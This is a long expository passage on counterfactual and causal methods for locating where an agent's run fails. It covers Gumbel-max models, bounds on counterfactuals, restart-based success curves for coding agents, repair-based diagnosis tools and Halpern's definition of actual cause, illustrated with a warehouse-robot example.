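With two possible outcomes, a common way to choose a link is to assume monotonicity. Driving slowly lowers the chance of a collision overall, so we assume it never causes a collision that driving fast would have avoided. This empties the "hit only if slow" column and gives 0.67. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the assumption as plausible but untestable, and look for an equivalent for more than two outcomes.

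They show why one is needed with an example of four outcomes. An action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The alternative action has probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Programs commonly lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and select the one where a random number lands. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the program lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. If it lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, the number gives outcome 4. The result of rerunning a simulator with the same seed can therefore depend on the order in which the programmer listed the outcomes.

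A switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 also seems wrong here, because the alternative action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such switches. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the change multiplied j's probability by more than it multiplied i's. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result can switch to 4 but not to 3. With two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, and the answer for the robot is again 0.67.

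The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome a score and picks the highest:

```
score of outcome j = log pⱼ + gⱼ,   where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)
```

Here pⱼ is the outcome's probability and uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each outcome. The formula for gⱼ (a Gumbel variable, hence the name) ensures that outcome j wins with probability pⱼ. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the g's and replaces the p's, so another outcome can beat the original winner only if its probability has risen relative to the winner's. The analyst doesn't know the g's, but can draw many sets of them and keep those in which the recorded outcome wins.

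Oberst and Sontag tried this on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulated doctor with full information treated 1,000 patients effectively. The researchers then hid each patient's glucose level and whether they had diabetes, estimated a model from the remaining data, and used it to train a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the doctor's on two standard evaluation methods, but it did much worse in the simulator. On average, the Gumbel-max counterfactuals overestimated the new policy's performance by about as much as the standard methods did.

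The counterfactuals were more useful for examining individual patients. In 10% of the recorded runs, the patient died but, according to the counterfactuals, would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the model, which had no glucose variable, predicted a quick discharge. A doctor reading the chart could spot the mistake at once. The method picked out a revealing case because its prediction was wrong. This is a good way to find faults in a model, but it isn't evidence that the Gumbel-max link is the right one, since the researchers didn't compare individual counterfactuals with what the simulator would have done with the same luck.

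Triantafyllou and colleagues also use Gumbel-max models in their experiments, but warn that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. Formal definitions of actual cause rely on counterfactuals, so a different model can change which actions count as causes.

### Objections, and reporting a range instead

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that stability can permit counterfactual outcomes it seems designed to exclude. Suppose a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Treatment multiplies the probability of "better" by 0.67 and leaves that of "bad" unchanged, so stability permits the conclusion that treatment would have given this patient the bad outcome, even if doctors know that the treatment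 never harms anyone.

The Gumbel-max model is also one of many that satisfy stability. Oberst and Sontag left open whether others existed, and Haugh and Singal found two that give different answers to the same question.

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that failing to see a possible outcome shouldn't make it more likely in the counterfactual. (A Markov decision process is a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action.) In their example, an outcome could have occurred in the recorded step but didn't. Its probability from another state is normally 0.6, but the Gumbel-max model raises this to 0.65. Their intuition is appealing, but no data could confirm it, and the same is true of stability.

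Both groups avoid picking a single link. They search all the links that fit the known probabilities and report the lowest and highest answers. For the robot, the range is 0.67 to 1. An analyst can then add assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range. Lally and colleagues assume, among other things, that seeing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely in the counterfactual. A collision at high speed then cannot lower the chance of a collision at low speed below its usual 0.1, and the range becomes 0.67 to 0.9. (Stability alone would fix the answer at 0.67 if it had to hold for runs in which the fast robot missed the worker as well. Lally and colleagues apply it only to the step that was actually recorded.)

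In Haugh and Singal's main example, an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast-cancer scans, and she dies of the disease. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the scans had gone ahead. Nobody observed how her cancer progressed, so Haugh and Singal infer many possible histories from her records and then search for the lowest and highest values that probability could have.

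One patient had no scans between her first negative result and her death. The probability that she would have survived with scans was always above 0.85. The gap between the bounds on this probability was about 10 percentage points without further assumptions, about 5 assuming stability, and about 1 assuming that better care never makes a patient worse. A second patient's cancer was found one period before her death, and she died despite treatment. The probability of such a death was only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 for an untreated patient, which suggests that her cancer was unusually aggressive. The lower bound on her probability of survival with scans was close to 0, and the range was wide. A calculation that skipped the inference step gave both women a survival probability of nearly 1, because few people die of breast cancer within five years. Its results could also fall outside the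 bounds.

Searching all possible links takes a lot of computation. In a Markov decision process, each value of the luck is a table giving the next state for every state and action, and even 10 states and 2 actions allow 10²⁰ such tables. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas can replace the search. Using them to compute a full set of bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from a Gumbel-max model.

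The width of the bounds depends mostly on how random the environment is. In a fairly predictable grid world, the average width was 0.08 with added assumptions and 0.10 without any. In a more random version of the same world, the widths were 0.55 and 0.65. A range that wide often won't support any conclusion about a single run, but a Gumbel-max model would hide that uncertainty by giving a single number.

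Lally and colleagues also use the bounds to find changes of action that would have helped even under the least favourable link. In a separate test of that worst case, these changes did better than those found with a Gumbel-max model in all five environments, partly because the method optimises the worst case and the Gumbel-max method doesn't. But this also makes the method cautious. When the bounds are wide, it tends to recommend what the agent did anyway, and for one disastrous sepsis run the Gumbel-max recommendations did better on average.

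All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) allow for probabilities estimated from limited data. They look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have secured a better outcome under every link and every set of probabilities that the data support. Suppose test drives establish only that the robot's chance of a collision is between 0.25 and 0.35 at high speed and between 0.05 and 0.15 at low speed. The probability that driving slowly would have prevented the collision could then be as low as 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, so its range grows from 0.67–1 to 0.4–1. We can no longer say that driving slowly would probably have prevented the collision.

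### How the recorded run loses its influence

These methods carry luck over one time step at a time, using what happened at step 5 of the record to simulate step 5 of the counterfactual run. Until the first changed action, both runs are in the same state and take the same action, so they must have the same result. In one of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis cases, all five counterfactual runs match the record exactly until the treatments diverge, and then differ from it and from each other.

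After that point, how much the record helps depends on the link. If each state and action has separate numbers, the record immediately stops being useful. With other links, its usefulness depends on whether the two runs could still reach some of the same states at the next step. A robot that has slowed down in the short aisle is still close to the recorded path, but one sent down the long aisle has different possible next positions, and how the wheels gripped on the wet floor may have no bearing on any of them.

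When the two sets of possible next states have no states in common, stability and the assumptions of Lally and colleagues no longer constrain the answer. The Gumbel-max model then gives the ordinary probabilities for a new run, because the record contains no information about the g's for the new outcomes, which played no part in the recorded step. An analyst who sees only the resulting number can't tell that it no longer reflects the recorded run, whereas the bounds get wider when this happens.

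Uncertainty also accumulates along a counterfactual path. If the path depends on five separate events, each with a probability between 0.67 and 1, the probability of all five is between 0.13 and 1. There is also no recorded luck to reuse after the last step of the original run. The collision ended the robot's run, so whether the slow robot would have gone on to fetch its box depends entirely on new random draws. Counterfactuals about a small change shortly before the failure are therefore usually more reliable than those about a large change near the start.

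### When nobody can rerun the agent

When the analyst has only a log and no model of the agent, the same three steps can still work if the analyst infers what type of agent produced the log. Déletang and colleagues did this to calculate that the unknown agent in the gated rooms would probably have taken the red pill again if the other gate had been open.

They start with equal odds that the agent prefers red or green. In their tests, an agent trained to prefer red took the red pill with probability 0.996, and one trained to prefer green took it with probability 0.004. Seeing the agent take red therefore raises the probability that it prefers red from 0.5 to 0.996. They then change the gate and recompute:

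```
P(red again) = 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992
```

Only the agent's type carries over from the observed run to the counterfactual one. The agent has a small chance of taking the "wrong" pill, and whether it does is drawn again for the counterfactual run, as happens when the robot's two speeds use separate random numbers.

The choice of reference population matters far more than that detail. Suppose a third, equally common kind of agent takes red in the room where the observation was made and green in the other room. The observation fits this kind of agent just as well as one that always prefers red, so each now has a probability of about 0.5. The probability that the agent would have taken red again falls from 0.992 to about 0.5, although the observed behaviour is the same.

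The analyst cannot tell from one observation which of these two populations to compare the agent with, and needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the agent or records of its behaviour in both rooms. Déletang and colleagues conclude that meaningful counterfactual claims about the agent are impossible without a suitable population to compare it with.

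## Finding the step at which the run was lost

So far the analyst has tested changes chosen in advance. But a coding agent may take sixty steps before it fails, and any of them could be where the run was lost. One way to narrow the search is to restart the agent from many points in the failed run and see how its chance of success changes from one point to the next.

### The chance of success from each point

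Shen and colleagues call this chance the prefix value. The history after t steps, hₜ, consists of the task and every action and observation so far.

```
V(hₜ) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ
        with the steps it has left
drop at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)
```

V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and, in a failed run, ends at 0. For the warehouse robot, we assume that a run succeeds if nobody gets hit, and that as the robot enters the aisle, the simulator decides whether the floor is wet.

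| Point in the run | V | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.88 | | |
| Robot takes the short aisle | 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Floor turns out wet | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.35 | 40% |
| Robot drives fast | 0 | 0.50 | 57% |

The drops always add up to the total loss, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

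```
(0.88 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0) = 0.88
```

So the shares of a failed run sum to 100%, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. The decisive step is the one that lowers those chances the most, here the choice of speed.

The but-for test treated the three facts equally, yet the aisle now gets only 3% of the loss. To see why, note that V before the robot chooses an aisle is an average over both aisles, 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.88. When the agent chooses between two actions, the drop is therefore a product:

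```
drop = P(agent would have acted otherwise) × (V after the other action − V after this one)
aisle:  0.2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.03
speed:  0.5 × (1 − 0)    = 0.50
```

The robot rarely takes the long aisle, and the short aisle rarely leads to harm. Both factors are therefore small, so the drop is tiny, even though taking the long aisle would have saved the worker.

If the robot always took the short aisle, V would not drop at that step. The prefix value measures each step against what the agent usually does, so a mistake the agent makes every time already lowers V at the start of the run. The curve is therefore better at finding occasional slips than design faults.

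The shares also depend on when each fact becomes fixed. If the puddle was already there when the run began, every restart from the beginning includes it, and V starts at 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. V then drops by 0.10 for the aisle (17% of the loss) and by 0.50 for the speed (83%). The wet floor gets no share of the loss, because no step of the run made it wet. To measure how much the puddle mattered, an analyst has to change the scenario as well as restart the agent.

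### Measuring the curve on coding agents

Nobody can calculate V for a language-model agent, so Shen and colleagues estimated it by counting successes among restarts. Their main agent was mini-swe-agent, a small open-source program that let the model Qwen3.6-27B work on a software bug for up to 100 steps. They ran it eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. If an agent never solves a task, V is 0 from the start and there is no loss to locate, so they took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. After discarding runs that did not replay exactly, they had 47 left to study.

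For each run they followed this procedure:

1. Restart the agent from the beginning, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that, with eight continuations at each point.
2. Find up to three pairs of neighbouring points whose success rates differ by at least 0.25. Test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half has the larger drop, until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
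3. Increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. Starting from the first point with no successes, run up to 24 continuations per point to find where the agent could no longer recover.

The last item is what they call a certified point of no return, the earliest step from which they can say with 95% confidence that V is at most 0.15 there and at later points. If all 24 continuations fail, their formula gives an upper limit on V of about 0.10. The certificate applies only to this agent with its remaining steps, so another agent or a human programmer might still rescue the run.

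Each run took 331 continuations on average, for a total of 15,576 across all runs. About 55 of the 331 served only to test steps that language-model judges had picked.

In one run on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the agent's sixth step was a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Of the continuations started before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of 32 started after it, even though a search command changes no files and looks harmless in a log.

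Most runs had no such sudden loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half of the total fall, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. In the median run the largest drop made up 39% of the fall. (The robot's 57% would count as a cliff.)

The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. The decisive step was a read in 81% of the runs, which is close to the 75% of all steps that were reads. Shen and colleagues think that the agent usually adopts a wrong diagnosis at this step, but they base this on a close reading of four runs, which is much weaker evidence than they have for the timing.

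### How far to trust the curve

A drop between two points is a difference between two noisy estimates. With 32 continuations at each point, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08. When a run erodes through several small drops, this noise can make the wrong one look largest. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves whose largest drop they knew. It found the exact step in 28% of the repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. So the method usually misses the exact step, even after hundreds of restarts. Estimates of the point of no return should be steadier, because they require only an upper limit on V, not a comparison between neighbouring steps.

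The search for midpoints misses some losses. A run that loses 0.1 between each pair of neighbouring points never triggers it, and neither does a fall followed by a recovery before the next restart point. The researchers also identify the decisive step from a smoothed curve that cannot rise. This keeps noise from looking like repeated losses and recoveries, but it flattened a real recovery in two of the runs.

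V can also fall simply because few steps remain. A continuation from step 60, for example, has only 40 of the 100 steps left. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% ran out of steps. For ten runs, the researchers repeated the first round of restarts, giving each continuation the full 100 steps. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

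This problem was much worse for a second agent, which used the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B and solved 34% of its runs, compared with 68% for the main agent. Its 60 failed runs looked similar at first, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median decisive step at 27% of the run. But 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, and giving them the full allowance of steps moved the decisive step later in all ten runs tested. For this agent, the curve barely distinguishes losing the task from running out of steps. Both agents used models from one family, the same surrounding program and the same set of tasks, so the decisive step may not come as early in other settings.

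Some failures can't be traced to a particular step, so a tool that always names one will sometimes do so without good evidence. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a point in the run with the chance of failure from the start, using tasks that involve calendars, refunds, files and stock records. Of 25 natural failures, 13 contained a stretch of history that made failure more likely. In 5 the agent was already likely to fail at the start, and 7 gave unstable results on replay. The paper also covers 50 runs with a mild fault planted in the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments. Only 7 of these gave a clear answer, while 23 were unstable and 20 were already likely to fail at the start.

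### Using the curve to restart

A restart is worthwhile when a fresh run with the remaining steps has a better chance than continuing. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which this advantage is at least 0.10. By their calculation, restarting there would raise the main agent's expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the decisive step gives 0.56, and at the point of no return 0.53. Restarting every run at step 10 lowers success by 0.07, because it throws away runs that were going to succeed. (Restarting at the step that a language-model judge had marked as the first mistake did not help either.)

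That comparison favours the measured points. The researchers built curves only for failed runs, and they assumed that a policy based on V would never restart a run that was going to succeed. A real controller would sometimes restart such a run by mistake.

They then carried out 240 actual restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing. The advantage seems to be real, but finding the restart point took hundreds of continuations, and anyone able to run that many could simply have attempted the task again. The curve is therefore useful in practice as a standard for judging predictors that need less computation. For the second agent, the calculated gain at the restart point was only 0.05, since an agent that usually fails is unlikely to succeed from a fresh start.

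### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

Shah looks for the responsible step by having the agent redraw each decision in turn and measuring how often the outcome changes. For the robot, this seems to give the opposite answer to the drops. The aisle choice ranks first, because restoring the run before it and letting the run continue gives a safe outcome 88% of the time. The figure is 85% when the run is restored before the floor's condition is settled, and 50% when it is restored before the choice of speed.

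Redrawing a step also redraws every later one, so the effect of redrawing it is the value of V just before that step, which includes every drop in V from that step on.

Shah's remedy is to take the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome, judged by whether the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. For the robot, that is the choice of speed. For the customer-support agent that issued an improper refund, it is the decision to refund, because redrawing the step after it mostly produces the same refund request. The rule picked the correct step in an invented three-step model whose middle step determined the outcome. Shah tested the rule only on models of this kind, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

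The rule finds the last step at which a different action could have saved the run, which need not be the step where V fell most. Suppose V falls from 0.90 to 0.10 at the first step and from 0.10 to 0 at the second. The first step is clearly the decisive one, but redrawing the second still rescues one run in ten, so with 200 branches the rule selects the second. With 20 branches, redrawing the second step would produce only about two successes, too few to distinguish reliably from none, and the rule might select the first. Collecting more data can therefore move the answer away from the step with the largest loss.

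### Halving the differences between two runs

Programmers had an automatic search for causes long before language-model agents. Andreas Zeller's delta debugging, which he applied to the states of running programs in 2002, starts from a run that passes and a similar run that fails, and narrows down the differences between them. With clear results at every test, it works like this:

```
P = passing run, F = failing run, D = list of differences between them
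while D contains more than one difference:
    apply half of D to P, and run the result
    if it fails:   F = this run, and D keeps the half just applied
    if it passes:  P = this run, and D keeps the other half
```

Each test removes half of the remaining differences, so 1,000 differences need about ten tests. Sometimes a mixture of the two runs neither passes nor fails in the original way, for example because it crashes with an unrelated error. The algorithm then cuts the list into smaller pieces and tries adding or removing each one. It may end with several differences that it cannot separate.

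Suppose the robot's passing run has the long aisle, a dry floor and slow driving. The worker stays safe when the search switches to the short aisle, and also when it then makes the floor wet. The only remaining difference from the failing run is the speed, so the search identifies speed as the cause. If it had changed the speed first and the floor second, it would have identified the aisle instead. Delta debugging finds a difference that separates a passing run from a failing one, but which difference it finds can depend on the order of the tests.

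The search suits ordinary programs better than language-model agents. Two runs of an agent soon differ in almost every sentence, and splicing half of one conversation into another may produce text that makes no sense. Test results can also be wrong by chance, and a single wrong result makes the search discard the half that contains the cause. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, all ten tests are right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

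*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) handles both difficulties in multi-agent systems. It replaces chosen messages with clean versions, repeats each rerun with the same set of random seeds, and counts a replacement as a repair if the success rate reaches a fixed threshold. It looks for every working set of replacements that contains no smaller working set. For the robot, it would list the aisle, the floor and the speed as three separate repairs. The method needs a clean version of each message, which is easy to supply when researchers have planted the errors but much harder after a natural failure.

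### Repairing the run

Many debugging tools correct a suspected step, continue the run and treat success as evidence that the step caused the failure.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The tool keeps the working correction that changes the least text. On arithmetic, programming, web-search and medical-search tasks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

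Accepting the best of three attempts can make an irrelevant change look like a fix. If we restore the warehouse robot to the moment before it chooses its speed and change only the worker's vest, the robot still has a 50% chance of driving slowly on each attempt. At least one of three attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so we would usually blame the vest for the failure. This mistake is less likely when an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter, carries out the rest of the run without any randomness.

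For the search tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody executed it. The paper gives two accounts of how it checked the arithmetic tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 repairs by hand on each search benchmark and judged 90.9% and 86.2% of them correct. The instructions for the model writing the corrections also included the right answer, with a request not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard, the web-search benchmark, fell by 21 percentage points, compared with a rate of 21.9% in the main experiment. Success on that benchmark may therefore have depended more on knowing the answer than on finding the right step.

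The programming results give another reason for caution, because they suggest that a method can be good at repairing runs without identifying what went wrong in them. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of failures without trying to locate the responsible step. CausalFlow repaired 41.2%, though with smaller edits.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed both to test diagnoses and to repair failed runs. They worked mainly with Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent writes plans and instructs other agents, such as one that browses the web. A failed run often contains several attempts, each with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and rewrites the plan or the coordinator's instruction there. DoVer then restores the saved state and continues the run three times.

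Ma and colleagues count the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. If fewer succeed, another model checks whether the agents carried out the new instruction. If they did so in at least two continuations, the diagnosis is partially validated when those runs made clear progress and refuted when they did not. All other results are inconclusive.

| Verdict on the diagnosis | AssistantBench | GAIA, mixed difficulty | GAIA, easiest level |
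|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Partially validated | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Refuted | 10 | 21 | 15 |
| Inconclusive | 48 | 57 | 18 |
| Total | 72 | 99 | 63 |

(AssistantBench and GAIA are collections of questions that require searching the web and using tools.)

One refuted diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, when it had already opened that file. The agent opened the file when told to, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the coordinator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had previously been inconclusive. The missing abilities had contributed to those failures, and rewriting the instructions could not have supplied them. A failed repair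 therefore doesn't rule out the suspected step, because the correction may have been bad or the agent may have been unable to follow it.

Successful repairs are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same continuations succeed with no edit. If an unedited continuation succeeds 30% of the time, at least two out of three succeed 22% of the time by luck:

```
3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22
```

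On the easiest GAIA tasks, DoVer validated 35% of its diagnoses. Magentic-One had solved 19 of those 45 tasks at its first attempt, so some of the failed runs might well have succeeded on a second try without an edit. This doubt is stronger for a test on mathematics problems with a different multi-agent system, where 49% of the edited continuations succeeded but the system had solved about 91% of the problems at first. Failed problems are harder than average, so chance probably explains less of the success than these overall rates suggest. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the answer at the end of the run, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed runs on the mixed GAIA tasks. That is a good argument for intervening earlier, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the edit helped beyond restarting the run.

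*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to revise the diagnosis. The method names a suspect step, writes a correction specific to that diagnosis, and replays the run with the correction. It then uses any change in the outcome as evidence for a final choice of step. *REFLECT* reports the highest accuracy on four benchmarks among methods that use the same language model as the investigator, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. It also includes two controls, a placebo and a correction at the wrong step.

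### Controls for a repair

Repairing a run at a given step shows that the failure was still avoidable then, but the step itself may not be at fault. Suppose a coding agent misreads a configuration file at step 3 and starts writing a faulty fix at step 12. A message at step 12 that states the correct setting may rescue the run, even though the mistake happened at step 3. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run.

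The most basic control is again an unchanged branch from the same restored state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) builds this into its score:

```
causal repair = success rate with the replacement action
              − success rate with the original action kept
```

Each rate comes from five continuations. If both are near one half, the standard error of their difference is about 0.3, so only a large effect would be clear in a single run. The calculation for the robot needs no sampling. In the next table, a repair at a step means forcing the long aisle, a dry floor or slow driving.

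| Measure | Aisle | Floor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in V | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Success after redrawing from this point | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Success after a repair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success after a repair, minus success with the original kept | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The third row has a three-way tie, which the subtraction in the fourth row breaks. The repair score in that row also has an advantage over the drop in V because it compares the action with a stated alternative, not with the robot's habits. For a robot that always takes the short aisle, the drop at the aisle is 0, but the repair score is still 0.15.

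Subtracting the unedited rate accounts for luck, but a correction is usually a message, and the agent may do better merely because the message made it look at the problem again. A placebo tests for this with a message of similar length and tone, inserted at the same step, that contains no diagnosis. If "please check your work carefully" rescues as many runs as the specific correction, the correction's success is little evidence that the suspected mistake caused the failure.

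The wrong-step control applies the correction at a step other than the suspected one. If it works equally well there, the repair doesn't show that the run was lost at the suspected step. For example, telling the robot to drive slowly prevents the collision whether the instruction comes before it chooses an aisle or before it chooses its speed. A correction that contains the right answer to the task will probably work at almost any step, so this control is especially important for CausalFlow's repairs on SealQA Hard. Each step also needs its own unedited baseline, because restarting earlier leaves more decisions to redraw and often has a higher success rate even without a correction.

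According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT ran its corrections with the model's temperature at 0 and its two controls at 0.2, so the controls were more random than the runs they were meant to match. A cleaner comparison would use the same temperature, restored state and number of continuations throughout.

Even a repair that passes all these controls can point to the wrong step. In the configuration example, the agent succeeds more often with the message at step 12 than with no edit or with the placebo, and it would also succeed more often than with a correction made after the point of no return. To find out whether the trouble began at step 3, the analyst has to restart the agent from just before and just after the misreading and compare the two success rates.

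## Causes that act together or stand in for one another

In the warehouse collision, changing the aisle, the floor or the speed was enough to keep the worker safe. Suppose a second robot had followed the first into the short aisle, and its brakes were too weak to stop it for him at any speed or on any floor. If the first robot had missed the worker, the second would have hit him a moment later.

No single change saves him any more. If the first robot drives slowly, the second one hits him, and if we take the second robot away, the first one still does. The but-for test therefore finds no single cause, although one particular robot plainly ran into him. (The outcome is still "a robot hits the worker", whichever robot it is.)

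### The modified definition of an actual cause

The case of the two rock-throwers has the same structure. In Halpern's version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. We would explain blaming Suzy by pointing out that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's modified version of 2015 turns this explanation into a test, in which the analyst changes the suspected cause and may hold other facts at the values they had in the actual run.

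A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome does not occur when we set X to x′ and hold those other variables at their actual values. The luck stays the same.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

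If the analyst holds nothing fixed, condition 2 is the but-for test, so any single event that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To apply the definition to the robots, let B = 1 mean that the second robot follows the first into the aisle. The model also needs variables for which robot hits the worker:

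```
H₁ = S × W × F         the first robot hits the worker
H₂ = B × (1 − H₁)      the second robot hits him if the first has not
C  = 1 if H₁ = 1 or H₂ = 1, otherwise 0
```

In the actual run, H₁ = 1, H₂ = 0 and C = 1. To test the first robot's speed, we set F = 0 and hold H₂ at its actual value. Then H₁ = 0 and C = 0, so driving fast was an actual cause. The same test shows that the short aisle and the wet floor were also actual causes. To test the second robot's presence, we set B = 0. The first robot still hits the worker, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that, so the second robot's presence was not a cause.

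This agrees with common sense, but it relies on a strange comparison, in which a robot without working brakes drives straight at the worker and doesn't hit him. No ordinary branch of the simulator would produce this, so the analyst would have to block the second collision by hand.

The result also depends on including H₁ and H₂. Without them, the worker gets hit in the model if S × W × F = 1 or B = 1, and no variable records that the second robot never touched him. The smallest sets that pass the test are then pairs, such as "the first robot drove fast and the second robot followed". Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause. That would be the right answer if the two robots had hit the worker at the same instant.

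The 2001 and 2005 versions would count each of two simultaneous hits as a cause by itself, because they let the analyst suppose that the other robot didn't hit. The same freedom produces false causes in other cases. Suppose that A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the analyst may suppose that B fired and C didn't. The 2005 version corrects this, but if a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody had poisoned, it still counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. Under the modified definition, the antidote is at most part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison.

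The modified definition is also stricter about contributions to a total. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50 kg, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only the larger polluter is a cause, because the fish would have died whatever the smaller one did. Halpern concedes that courts would typically want to hold both companies liable in the last case.

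### Agents that react to each other

Triantafyllou and colleagues found that these definitions can go wrong when the events are decisions by agents who respond to what has already happened.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and he always poisons it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Preventing the death requires intervening on both actions, because if he skips the first chance, he will use the second. The but-for test therefore identifies the cause as a pair of actions, poisoning the water and then not poisoning it. But leaving the water alone did not contribute to the death. The modified definition avoids this mistake by holding the second action fixed, which makes the poisoning a cause by itself.

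The modified definition does worse on their other example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches him and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But choosing the wine would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

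A common remedy for such cases is to ignore any alternative that is less normal than what actually happened. But an assassin who knowingly poisons a drink that contains the antidote is behaving abnormally, so here the remedy also discards the comparison that makes the poisoning a cause, which leaves the death with no cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Find a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if the agents had acted differently, and that contains no smaller set that would do.
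2. Make those changes, and check what each agent would have known when it took each of the actions.
3. Count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information as in the actual run. Treat the other actions as background conditions.

In the water example, if the assassin had not poisoned the water at his first chance, he would have found it clean at his second. His second action is therefore a background condition, and the first poisoning is the cause. In the antidote example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is not in the set.

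The same problem should be common with language-model agents, since almost every step responds to earlier ones. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder at step 8, and would otherwise have deleted it at step 9. Saving the folder requires changing both steps, but only step 8 caused the loss, because the folder was already gone by step 9.

The new procedure gives a less convincing answer for the two robots. It works only with the agents' actions, so it cannot hold fixed the fact that the second robot never touched the worker. Saving him takes one change by each robot, such as the first driving slowly and the second staying out of the aisle. If the second robot could not see how fast the first was going when it entered the aisle, both robots' actions count as parts of the cause.

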